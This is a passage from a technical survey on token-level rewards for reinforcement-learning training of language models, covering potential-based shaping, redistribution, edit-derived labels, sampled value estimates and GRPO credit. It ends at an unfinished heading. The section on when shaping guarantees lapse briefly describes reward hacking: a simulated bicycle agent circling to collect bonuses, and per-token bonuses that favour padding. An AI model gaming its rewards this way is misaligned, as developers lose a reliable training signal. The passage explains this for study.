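The potentials telescope as the values did, leaving Φ(finished text) − Φ(prompt). If every finished text has a potential of zero, the totals for all answers to a prompt shift by the same amount. This doesn't change their ranking or the optimal policy under the KL penalty.

This holds even for a very bad potential. In the two-token example, suppose Φ is −5 after a, 3 after b, and zero at the start and for finished texts. Writing a first earns −5, and writing b first earns 3. The second token of aa then earns 2 + 5 = 7, which brings the total back to 2. The second token of ba earns 1 − 3 = −2, so its total is still 1. A model that learned only from immediate rewards would write b first, while one that learned from totals would have the same goal as before.

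A good potential also makes the immediate reward informative. Setting Φ to V for every unfinished prefix, and to zero for finished texts, gives the ideal rewards in the table. The choice of potential therefore affects how easily a model learns, but not what it should learn. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for several algorithms that learn a value for each action, adding the shaping rewards has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as initial value estimates.

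Shaping can also use an existing reward model. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) runs the reward model after every token and uses the change in score as that token's reward. In the paper's example, a reward model gives 0.8 to an answer confirming that Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and most of the credit goes to the opening "Yes". The token rewards add up to the score for the full answer minus the score for the prompt alone, so the goal is unchanged even if the scores for partial answers are poor.

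### When the guarantee lapses

Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition to the reward that is not a difference of potentials can make a worse policy optimal, unless more is known about the task. Several common practices violate the conditions.

In 1998, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for each step that moved it towards its destination, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting bonuses on every lap. With potentials, it would have lost as much reward by moving away as it had gained by moving closer. A text can't return to an earlier prefix, but it can collect more bonuses by getting longer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay the ending. With a bonus of 0.01 per token, 100 tokens of padding would earn as much as getting the treaty's year right.

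Developers often clip rewards, which means limiting them to a fixed range, to keep training stable. Clipping can cut off the part of a later reward that was meant to cancel an earlier one. If the rewards from the bad potential above are limited to between −2 and 2, all four texts end with a total of 0, and the original preferences disappear. Clipping distorts the ideal rewards less because they are smaller, but limiting them to between −1 and 1 still raises the optimal probability of ab, the worst text, from 0.072 to 0.107.

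**Nonzero potential at the end.** *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that, for tasks of finite length, the only requirement on the potential is that it is zero at the end. Some methods deliberately break this requirement. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) uses an attempt's progress along a reference solution as the potential, and keeps that potential when the attempt fails instead of resetting it to zero. Two failed attempts that would both have scored zero can then receive different total rewards. This partial credit may help on long tasks where success is rare, but it changes the goal.

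Some training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. The shaping term must then be γΦ(prefix + token) − Φ(prefix), with the same γ, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states. If the shaping term uses γ = 0.99 but the total is not discounted, a constant potential of 1 lowers the total by 0.01 for each extra token, which penalises longer texts.

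**A potential that changes during training.** Sources differ on how serious a problem a changing potential is. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions of an answer's remaining length as a potential. It recommends freezing the predictor first, because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the predictor is updated along with the language model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee can survive a changing potential. The proof requires the number added on reaching a prefix to be the same number subtracted on leaving it. If a prefix has a potential of 0.5 on arrival and an update raises it to 0.7 before the next token is scored, −0.2 is left in the total. Scoring each finished answer with a single version of the potential avoids this mismatch.

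A method can keep the total credit fixed without being a form of shaping. Some methods multiply an answer's advantage by a positive weight for each token, with the weights averaging 1. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with two independent tokens that contribute equally to the reward. With weights of 1.9 and 0.1, the expected update for the first token is 19 times as large as for the second, although the total credit is unchanged.

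### Scores for prefixes that the data leave open

The reward, the reference model and β together determine the value of a prefix. An ordinary reward model need not return anything close to this value when it is given an unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on finished texts and still assign any score at all to a prefix.

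The loss depends only on the scores of finished texts, so two reward models that agree on every finished text have the same loss, however much they disagree about prefixes. Even unlimited comparisons of finished texts could not distinguish between them.

Rashid and colleagues describe a reward that is zero for every token except the last, which receives the whole score. This reward fits the comparisons perfectly. Suppose a developer uses it to steer a frozen reference model by multiplying each candidate token's probability by exp(score / β) and rescaling. Every candidate has the same score until the last position, so the model writes everything before it without guidance. In the two-token example, the first token is a with probability 0.5 instead of 0.607. In a 300-token answer about the treaty, the model would normally write the false year long before the reward had any effect.

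Wrong prefix scores do more damage in steering than in shaping. If the reward model returns −5 after a and 3 after b, the steered model chooses b first 99.97% of the time, and the best text almost never appears. Shaping with the same numbers did not change the goal, because a later reward cancelled each error. Steering rescales the probabilities at every token, so later scores cannot undo the choice once the model has written b.

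Although the theorem shows that the training data permit arbitrary prefix scores, a trained network's prefix scores are usually not arbitrary, because it computes them with the same weights as its scores for finished texts. In Rashid and colleagues' tests on summaries of Reddit posts, steering with a reward model trained on finished texts gave an average reward of 1.57, compared with −0.11 for ordinary sampling. Part of that gain may come from always choosing the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. Training the reward model on prefixes as well raised the average to 2.36.

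Calculating the true value instead is rarely feasible, because it requires a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Sampling some of them can give a poor estimate when β is small, because rare continuations with high rewards dominate the average. If one continuation in 1,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the value at β = 0.1 is about 0.31. About nine times out of ten, a sample of 100 continuations would include none with a reward of 1, and the estimate would be 0.

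### What a correct split can add

With exact values, token rewards lead to the same optimal model as the score for the whole text, but they can help a model get there more efficiently. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) examine how useful token rewards are when the model that supplies them has the same starting point and training data as the model that learns from them. In their mathematics experiments, they first trained a model aggressively on a fixed set of answers, then used its log-ratios as token rewards to train the original model again under tighter limits. The second model performed at least as well as the first, with a much smaller KL divergence from the original. The token rewards helped separate useful changes from unnecessary drift, without any new judgements about which answers were good.

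Errors in the original score carry over to the token rewards. If a reward model gives the same score to the two answers about the Earth's crust, the ideal token rewards for their wrong words, "iron" and "calcium", are also the same. These rewards mark either word as a mistake only if the reward model scores answers that say "aluminium" higher. If annotators tend to prefer confident answers, an exact split of the score across tokens will reward the tokens that make an answer sound confident.

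Splitting a finished answer's score among its tokens therefore adds no information about what people want. Identifying the sentence an annotator objected to requires another source, such as the marked spans that Wu and colleagues collected. Rewards based on those spans can correct the original score, but they also change what the model is trained to maximise, so the guarantees for an exact split no longer apply.

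## Where token-level rewards come from

Because the ideal token reward is out of reach for real text, developers estimate it or bring in judgements about individual words from another source. Human annotators can mark faulty spans, and the log-ratio between two models gives an implicit reward. Four other approaches need neither:

| Approach | What goes in | What a token's number represents | Main cost |
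|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | An answer and a stronger model's correction of it | Whether the editor would keep or change the token | One correction per training answer |
| Redistribution | A finished answer and an existing reward model | The token's share of the final score | Almost none |
| Sampling | An unfinished answer and a way to check finished ones | The change in the chance of success | Many extra continuations |
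| Coherent reward model | Comparisons of finished answers | The change in the expected final score | A modified training loss |

### Corrections by a stronger model

If a stronger model rewrites a poor answer with as few changes as possible, the changed words show which parts it treated as faulty. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an answer lists oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, and the edited version replaces "iron" with "aluminum". In their experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2 edited the less preferred answer from each pair in a standard dataset.

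*TLCR* (token-level continuous reward, 2024) uses edits by GPT-4 to label each token. GPT-4 receives a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and makes minimal changes to improve the rejected answer. A program then finds the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rejected answer into the edited one. Comparing the rejected answer with the preferred one would be less useful, because the two usually differ in many places that have nothing to do with quality.

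Suppose the rejected answer is "The war really ended in 1847" and the editor changes it to "The war ended in February 1848". If each word is one token, the labels are:

| Rejected answer | The | war | really | ended | in | – | 1847 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | neutral | neutral | negative | neutral | neutral | – | negative |
| **Edited answer** | The | war | – | ended | in | February | 1848 |
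| **Label** | neutral | neutral | – | neutral | neutral | positive | positive |

The next step is to train a discriminator, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads a token with its prefix and estimates the probability that the token is positive. Its training targets are 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. The reward is

reward = 2 × P(positive) − 1

A token with a probability of 0.1 gets a reward of −0.8, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0. The discriminator can score new text without using GPT-4 again, so the main expense is one round of editing, here for about 45,000 pairs.

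The graded rewards worked better than fixed ones. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, the model trained with TLCR scored 5.04. Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 gave 4.89, and PPO with an ordinary sequence-level reward gave 4.68. A sequence-level reward model trained on GPT-4's edited pairs gave only 4.21, so access to the edited text does not explain the gain by itself. GPT-4 was both editor and judge, but five human annotators also chose TLCR's answer 45% of the time when they picked the best of four.

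Xu and colleagues instead define an answer's score as the average of its token rewards and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to the edited and original versions. Tokens before the first edit have the same prefix in both versions, so they get the same rewards, which cancel in the loss if the versions are equally long. After an edit, even matching tokens have different prefixes, but the method assumes that their rewards stay the same.

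In this experiment, the edited data mattered much more than the token rewards. With Claude as the judge, the model trained with token rewards beat a fixed reference model 51.6% of the time. A sequence-level reward trained on the same edits reached 51.2%, and PPO trained on the original comparisons reached 46.5%. The margin of error was 1.8 points, so the 0.4-point difference between the first two could easily be chance. PPO did reach its best performance faster with token rewards, in two hours instead of four.

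Edit labels can penalise words that are not mistakes. The answer about the Earth's crust correctly said that iron contributes to the planet's core, but the editor had to replace this with a sentence about aluminium because an earlier word was wrong. The labels also reflect the editor's preferences. TLCR's discriminator penalised "samoosa" as if it were a misspelling of "samosa", although it is the usual spelling in South Africa.

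Keeping only positive or only negative rewards causes a different problem by skewing the length of answers. *TLCR* reports that without negative rewards, the model wrote longer answers, which earned more positive rewards. Without positive rewards, it wrote shorter answers, which incurred fewer penalties.

### Variations on editing

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, train a smaller model to rewrite solutions and use its token probabilities to set the rewards. The rewriter receives a question, a correct solution and the solution to be scored. If it gives a token a low probability, it would probably have replaced that token. The method subtracts 0.5 from each probability and limits the result to between −0.1 and 0 in wrong solutions, and to between 0 and 0.5 in correct ones. In a wrong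 solution, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets 0, and one with a probability of 0.02 gets −0.1. The method suits mathematics better than open-ended writing because the rewriter needs a correct solution to work from.

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues train a reward model to output the preferred answer when given the rejected one, and to copy the preferred answer unchanged. The method needs no outside editor. Tokens in a new answer get +1 until the answer first differs from the reward model's output. After that, each token that differs from the reward model's prediction gets −1 and the others get 0.

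One benefit in their tests on dialogue summaries was that the new token rewards made summaries only slightly longer. The preferred summary was the longer one in 61% of the training pairs, and ordinary PPO raised the average length of a 2-billion-parameter model's summaries from 147 to 162. With the new token rewards, the average was 149. The drawback is that the preferred answer may be worded quite differently from the rejected one, so a difference between them is not necessarily a fault in the rejected answer.

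A judge model can also quote the faulty passages without rewriting them. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o quotes good and bad spans, and software matches them to tokens in the answer. About 30% of tokens receive a non-zero reward. Depending on the dataset, 0.9% to 2.5% of the quoted spans do not match the answer exactly. In *BALTO* (2026), a judge checks each factual claim and quotes the wrong part. If the software cannot isolate that part reliably, it marks the whole claim, which also penalises correct words next to the error.

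### Splitting an existing reward model's score

Redistribution needs no editor and no new training. RED rewards each token by the change in an existing reward model's score, which it gets by applying the model's output layer at every token instead of only the last. This takes little compute, but it relies on scores that the reward model was never trained to produce. Rashid and colleagues proved that comparisons of finished answers leave the scores of prefixes undetermined. If the score falls by 5 after a harmless word and recovers after the next, RED penalises the first word and rewards the second. The total is still correct, but neither reward reflects the quality of its word.

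Measurements suggest that this problem is common. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models of seven sizes and types, then tested how often they picked the better of two answers from the first half of each. They were right 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 84% to 94% on finished answers. With a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the score typically jumped by about 3 points from one token to the next.

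Li and colleagues nevertheless found that RED helped. On a question-answering dataset, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a LLaMA-7B model trained with RED to those of the starting model 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for ordinary PPO. The benefit was less clear with the newer LLaMA3-8B, where RED raised wins from 38.0% to 44.5% but also losses from 25.5% to 31.5%.

The researchers also added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still beat ordinary PPO when the noise was as large as the normal variation in the rewards. PPO can apparently tolerate badly placed rewards as long as the total is right, which fits the theory of potential-based shaping. RED's success is therefore weak evidence that its rewards fall on the right tokens.

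RED did much worse in an independent test. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several methods under the same settings. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers, RED scored 13.2% and plain GRPO scored 37.4%. One possible reason is that GRPO has no value network to learn which rewards will later cancel.

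**Attention weights.** Attention-based credit (ABC) divides the final score according to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's state at the last token. Suppose the treaty answer with the false year scores 0.2, and 40% of the attention falls on the year. The false year then gets a reward of +0.08, probably the largest in the answer. Subtracting 1 from every score would change that reward to −0.32 without affecting the reward model's training loss, so the reward's sign depends on an arbitrary constant. In Li and colleagues' question-answering test, ABC gave an average reward of −0.43, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO and 3.48 for RED.

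Hu and colleagues propose DATC, which uses the reward model's gradient to estimate how the score would change if each written token became slightly more likely. It gives more weight to tokens where the planned update should raise the score most, and keeps the average weight at 1. DATC reached 49.6% on AlpacaEval. Shuffling its weights among the tokens of each answer lowered this to 32.6%, which is worse than equal weights, so the placement of the weights mattered. The estimate holds only for small changes to the answer, and the reward model must split text into the same tokens as the language model.

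### Sampling continuations

The value of a prefix can also be estimated by finishing the answer several times. The language model writes K continuations from the prefix, a program checks each one, and the average reward is the Monte Carlo estimate of the value:

V(prefix) ≈ (1/K) · (reward of continuation 1 + … + reward of continuation K)

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this estimate is the share of continuations that end correctly. In the treaty example, the share would rise by about 0.3 when the model writes 1848 and fall by about 0.7 when it writes 1847, matching the advantages worked out earlier. VinePPO, which Zhang describes, uses this estimate in place of PPO's value network and did better than PPO on two sets of mathematics problems.

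The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Taking eight continuations after every token of a 300-token answer requires 2,400 continuations. If they average 150 tokens, the model has to generate 360,000 extra tokens to score one answer. Even then, when the true chance of success is about one half, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.25, which would hide the effect of most single tokens. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 200 continuations per prefix. Scoring only the ends of steps takes much less computation but loses token-level detail.

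Sampling measures how a token affects the outcome, not whether the token is correct. If a model usually corrects a mistake later, the mistake barely lowers the value. A weaker model might fail after the same mistake, which would lower the value sharply. Zhang also warns that restarting a model from saved text may not exactly reproduce its original state, and recommends measuring how much repeated estimates vary.

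A learned value model avoids sampling at every prefix, but it can be very inaccurate. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, tested an ordinary value model on mathematics problems. They chose nine evenly spaced prefixes in each of 16 answers and compared the model's predictions with the results of eight continuations from each prefix. In the middle third of an answer, its average squared error was 0.29. Always predicting 0.5 would have done better, because its squared error can't exceed 0.25.

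They address this by giving the value model other attempts at the same problem, along with the result of each. These attempts show what a correct answer looks like and where this language model tends to go wrong. The error in the middle third fell to 0.12. Providing only the correct answer helped less. The attempt being scored has to be left out of the context, since otherwise the value model can use its result to give every prefix the same value.

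Manvi and colleagues used the more accurate values to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 answers, with each token's reward equal to the change in estimated value. The model solved 29.3% of problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 11.5% when the rewards came from the ordinary value model and 19.0% with GRPO. The approach needs a value model that can process dozens of long attempts at once, and they tested it only on mathematics with a single language model.

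### Reward models trained to score unfinished answers

Nikulkov addresses RED's weakness by training the reward model to give sensible scores throughout the answer. The method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), uses the usual comparisons of finished answers and adds two terms to the loss. With r(k) for the score after token k and r(end) for the final score, the loss for a pair of answers is

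Bradley–Terry loss + 0.1 · Σ (r(k) − r(k+1))² + 0.01 · Σ (r(k) − r(end))²

The sums run over the tokens of both answers. The middle term, smoothness, pulls each score towards the next. The last term, lookahead consistency, pulls every intermediate score towards the final one.

Training with squared error makes the intermediate scores behave like values because the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean, which is also the value used in the treaty example. However, this mean is taken over continuations in the training data, which may differ from what the model being trained would write.

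In both added terms, training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one. The smoothness term has a clear mathematical reason for this, because if both scores could move, the best fit would put each score halfway between the previous one and the expected next one. For the lookahead term, the stated reason is to protect accuracy on finished answers, but the published figures show lower accuracy with a fixed target (72.8%) than without one (83.8%) when lookahead was the only added term and had a weight of 1.

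At the small weights in the main experiments, finished answers were not a problem. The table gives the share of test pairs in which each reward model picked the better answer:

| Base model | Ordinary, finished | Ordinary, first half | TCRM, finished | TCRM, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 86.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
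| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |

The improvement on half-finished answers was large for bigger models and slight for some small ones. Implicit rewards did better than TCRM on half-finished answers for the smaller models, but they were 6 to 11 points less accurate on finished answers.

In one example, the answer to a prompt for the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 where it should have 8. The TCRM score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. The ordinary reward model's scores fluctuate throughout and don't clearly show the error.

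Nikulkov also checked whether each intermediate score equals the average final score of answers that begin with the same prefix. If it did, the remaining error would be unrelated to the current score. Instead, prefixes with high scores tended to finish higher still, and those with low scores lower still, so the model was not fully using the text so far. The score also often jumped sharply at the end-of-answer token, which is reasonable because until then the answer could still add an error or a missing fact.

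A frozen TCRM model can serve as both the reward model and the value network in PPO. In one test, this cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A separate reward model gave the answers similar scores, so their quality did not clearly improve.

### What information each reward contains

These sources can reward the answers about the Earth's crust differently. An editor can mark "iron" as wrong if it correctly identifies aluminium as the third most abundant element, even if the human comparisons never singled out that word. But if the editor makes the same mistake as the answer, it will leave "iron" in place, or may even replace a correct word.

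Redistribution and TCRM rely only on comparisons of finished answers, so they can mark "iron" as wrong only if the reward model scores answers that say "aluminium" higher than answers that say "iron".

Sampling could identify "iron" if a program checked the list of elements. It would miss "iron" if the program checked only whether the answer named three elements, or if there were no program, as with most questions about tone or style. Sampling also counts any solution that reaches the right number as a success, even if the reasoning is faulty, so it does not penalise the faulty steps.

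### Agreement with human judgement

Few studies have tested whether these rewards fall on the words that people would blame. TLCR's discriminator matched the labels of held-out tokens 81.4% of the time, but those labels came from GPT-4's edits. Neither *TLCR* nor Xu and colleagues compared the edits with words that people had marked independently.

Studies of error marking in general give mixed support for relying on a model's judgement. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found only moderate agreement between language models and skilled human annotators on three tasks, including finding translation errors, though the models made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers did. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports high rates of human approval when at least two of four models agreed on the token where an answer went wrong, with a tolerance of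 three tokens either way, but approving a suggestion is an easier test than finding the error unaided.

Human annotators also disagree about where the errors are. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between different annotators' error spans was at most 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. A token reward is unlikely to match one annotator's marks much more closely than another annotator does.

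Whole steps are easier to judge than single tokens. ProcessBench is a collection of mathematics solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if any. Its F1 score, out of 100, combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones. Nikulkov tested several reward models trained only on outcomes. TCRM trained on mathematics did best, scoring 44.9, just ahead of the best implicit reward at 43.2. Applying ABC to the same model gave only 24.7, so attention located the faulty step much less accurately than changes in the reward model's score did. A far larger model trained on step-by-step labels reached 78.3.

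TCRM based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on general chat data picked the better of two half-finished answers 84.7% of the time, but scored only 23.7 on finding the step where a solution goes wrong. Predicting which answer people will prefer is evidently a different skill from finding such errors.

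## Training a model on token-level rewards

A training run repeats one cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The model writes answers, the software scores them, and an update slightly changes the model's weights. Token rewards serve as the credit for each token, which determines whether the update makes that token more or less likely.

### One update, from answers to probabilities

GRPO is the usual baseline for token-level rewards because it gives every token in an answer the same credit. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward R. The advantage of an answer is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

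A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose the model answers the treaty question four times, and a program gives 1 to the three answers with the right year and 0 to the one with the wrong year. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four answers were right or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

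The update then adds up one term for every token in every answer:

update = Σ credit × gradient of log P(token | prefix)

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the token's log-probability fastest. A positive credit raises the token's probability, and a negative credit lowers it. In GRPO, the credit is the advantage, A.

To see roughly how this affects one token, suppose training could adjust the scores of the three possible years directly, with a step size of 0.1. The wrong answer's credit of −1.73 would then lower the score of 1847 by 0.128 and raise the score of 1848 by 0.122. The probability of 1847 would fall from 0.260 to 0.215, and that of 1848 would rise from 0.705 to 0.751. A real update is less direct because it changes weights that all tokens share.

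Some training code makes several updates from one batch of answers. Such code usually clips the change in each token's probability, so that a token stops contributing to the updates once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in the direction its credit favours.

### Credit that varies within an answer

A dense reward adds a separate term for each token or group of tokens:

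credit = A + α · w

Here w comes from the dense reward, and α is the weight the developer gives it. If the dense reward is a change in value, it is already an advantage, and the code can use it directly. The code generally has to add up other token rewards from each token to the end of the answer, because a token's benefit may appear only in later rewards.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, use a Monte-Carlo reward of the first kind. They cut each answer at five fixed positions and sample four continuations from each cut. The credit for each of the six segments is the change in the share of continuations that end correctly, starting from an assumed 0.5. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1.73 and α = 1, the credits might look like this:

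| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at its end | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in success rate | +0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total credit | −1.48 | −1.73 | −2.23 | −1.98 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The third segment, where the answer mostly goes wrong, gets the heaviest penalty. The first segment improved the chance of success, but its credit is still negative because the outcome of the whole answer outweighs that improvement.

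Methods also differ in how they put token rewards on a common scale. PRIME takes its token rewards from an implicit reward model, which it trains alongside the language model using only whether each finished answer was right. According to *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PRIME normalises the rewards of all tokens in a group together. If rewards tend to be higher near the start of an answer, early tokens will get extra credit in every answer, good or bad. SPRO, the method proposed in the same paper, uses log-ratios from the language model being trained instead of a separate reward model. At each step, it compares an answer's running total of these log-ratios only with the other answers' totals at the same step.

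### What sampled rewards cost

Comparing training methods after an equal number of updates, as researchers often do, favours the Monte-Carlo reward, because most of its compute goes into generating continuations that the model never trains on. Singh and colleagues therefore gave every method the same budget, measured both in generated tokens and in hours of training time. They carried out 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. They tested dense rewards only on the four Qwen models.

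The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on difficult competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each update used eight answers to each of eight problems, and the token budget was 12.25 million. With the Monte-Carlo reward, continuations used 91% of the tokens, so the budget allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO.

After the same number of updates, the model trained with the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the GRPO model. However, it was 14.3 points less accurate with the same number of generated tokens and 7.8 points less accurate with the same training time. The accuracy gap is smaller at equal training time than at equal tokens because a computer can generate many continuations at once, whereas GRPO spends most of its time on updates.

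The researchers also tried using fewer continuations, and replacing them with a critic, a simple model that predicts the chance of success from the language model's internal state. The table shows the difference in final accuracy between each method and GRPO, in percentage points. The comparisons use new random seeds, so the figure for four continuations at equal tokens differs slightly from the one above.

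| Dense reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Monte-Carlo, 4 continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Monte-Carlo, 2 continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Monte-Carlo, 1 continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, outcome minus predicted success | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Sampling one continuation per cut was far more efficient than sampling four, because sampling randomness added little noise to the update. The critics performed about as well as GRPO with the same number of tokens, but fitting them increased training time by nearly a quarter.

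Those comparisons at equal time stop when the faster method has used up its tokens, which could cut off a method that improves slowly at first. A further study trained four versions of the dense reward for as long as GRPO, and none beat it. The original version trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. A version that also trained on its continuations trailed by 5.2 points because the extra updates took so long. The two closest versions each trailed by 1.1 points, and for one of them the difference could be due to chance.

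Singh and colleagues got a larger gain from the same budget by using it to choose training problems. They picked problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time, because a group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives GRPO no training signal. At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, although starting ordinary GRPO with twice the learning rate came within half a point of the same result.

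These findings apply to short runs on small models, with mathematics problems that have numeric answers. The main experiments capped answers at 380 tokens, and 73% of the untrained model's answers hit that limit, so the model partly learned to finish within it. With a limit of 768 tokens, the Monte-Carlo reward's deficit at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points. VinePPO reported that its method beat GRPO, but it started from models already trained on the task and sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step. Singh and colleagues tested an adaptation with different settings, so their result does not overturn VinePPO's.

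### A well-aimed reward can still do harm

Dense rewards can also reduce accuracy when they are weighted too heavily. In a separate study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Singh and colleagues gave every method 32 updates, at a learning rate ten times higher, and varied the weight α on the Monte-Carlo reward. Accuracy was within 3 points of GRPO's at weights from 0.25 to 1, but 12.4 points below GRPO's at a weight of 5.

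The researchers checked whether the reward was crediting the wrong tokens. They compared the direction of the reward's update with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The comparison covered only the part of the update that GRPO could not have produced by changing its weights on whole answers. The average cosine was 0.84 before training. In the runs with the heavy weight, it stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, even as accuracy in one of them fell from 25% to 12%.

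The gradient gives the best direction only for a very small step from the model's current parameters, and a heavy weight changes the model a lot. By the end of training, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with a light weight, and its choice of tokens had become much more random. Answer lengths hardly changed, so padding did not cause this. When the researchers used a weight of 4 and shuffled the credits at random within each answer, accuracy ended 7.4 points higher than with the credits left in place. Random credits probably cancel out over many updates, while consistent ones keep pushing the model in the same direction.

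Checking a reward's direction is a poor substitute for training with it. In the direction test, an implicit reward taken from the model's own log-ratio had a cosine of about zero. Even when a reward does point the right way, the test cannot show how large a weight is safe.

### Token rewards without extra sampling

An existing process reward model already scores each step of a solution, and its developers have already paid for its training. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, divide each step's score among its tokens. Their method, P2T, asks how the score would change if a padding token, which normally carries no content, took a given token's place. Running the reward model again for every token would be slow, so P2T estimates all the changes from one forward and one backward pass:

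influence ≈ (gradient of the step's score) · (token's embedding − padding token's embedding)

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. P2T ignores the sign of each influence and converts its size to a share of the total within the step. If S is the step's score, the reward is

token reward = S + 0.5 × share × S

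If a faulty step scores −0.8, a token with 60% of the influence gets −1.04, and one with 10% gets −0.84. P2T adds these scores to the advantage from the final answer, so every token gets credit for both the outcome and its step.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics tests. GRPO raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.0%. Adding the step scores without dividing them raised it further to 50.6%, and P2T reached 53.8%. P2T beat GRPO on every test for every model in the main experiments, including models for images and text. A second comparison started from a different 7-billion-parameter model and trained every method on the same mathematics and programming problems:

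| Method | Four mathematics tests | Two programming tests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 30.8% | 8.3% | 23.3% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| PRIME | 41.0% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SPRO | 42.2% | 30.8% | 38.4% |
| GRPO + P2T | 44.0% | 34.1% | 40.7% |

PRIME's token rewards helped in mathematics but not in programming, where plain GRPO did better. Wu and colleagues suggest that PRIME's weakness is that it has to learn its reward model during training, from outcomes alone.

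Dividing each step's score among its tokens accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points that P2T gains over GRPO. This is surprising because the division changes the average token's reward very little. The shares within a step add up to 1, so in a step of 50 tokens the average share is 2%, and the average token's reward changes by only 1%. A few tokens with large shares could explain the gain, but the reported results don't include the spread over repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference is noise.

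The choice of process reward model mattered as much as the method. With the weakest of three reward models, accuracy was 50.0%, only 2 points above GRPO. Accuracy was 52.6% when the signs were used, so that tokens that raised the step's score got more credit than those that lowered it. Replacing the padding token with an end-of-turn token reduced accuracy to 50.3%, probably because the end-of-turn token itself affects how the reward model judges a solution.

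P2T assigns most credit to whole steps. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recommend similar caution about splitting rewards among tokens when the reward comes from human preferences. People tend to judge whole claims and sentences, so dividing a score among words can turn noise in the score into misleading token rewards. Their method first rewrites each sentence in several ways, measures how the answer's score changes, and uses those changes to divide the score among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

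### Whether the two studies conflict

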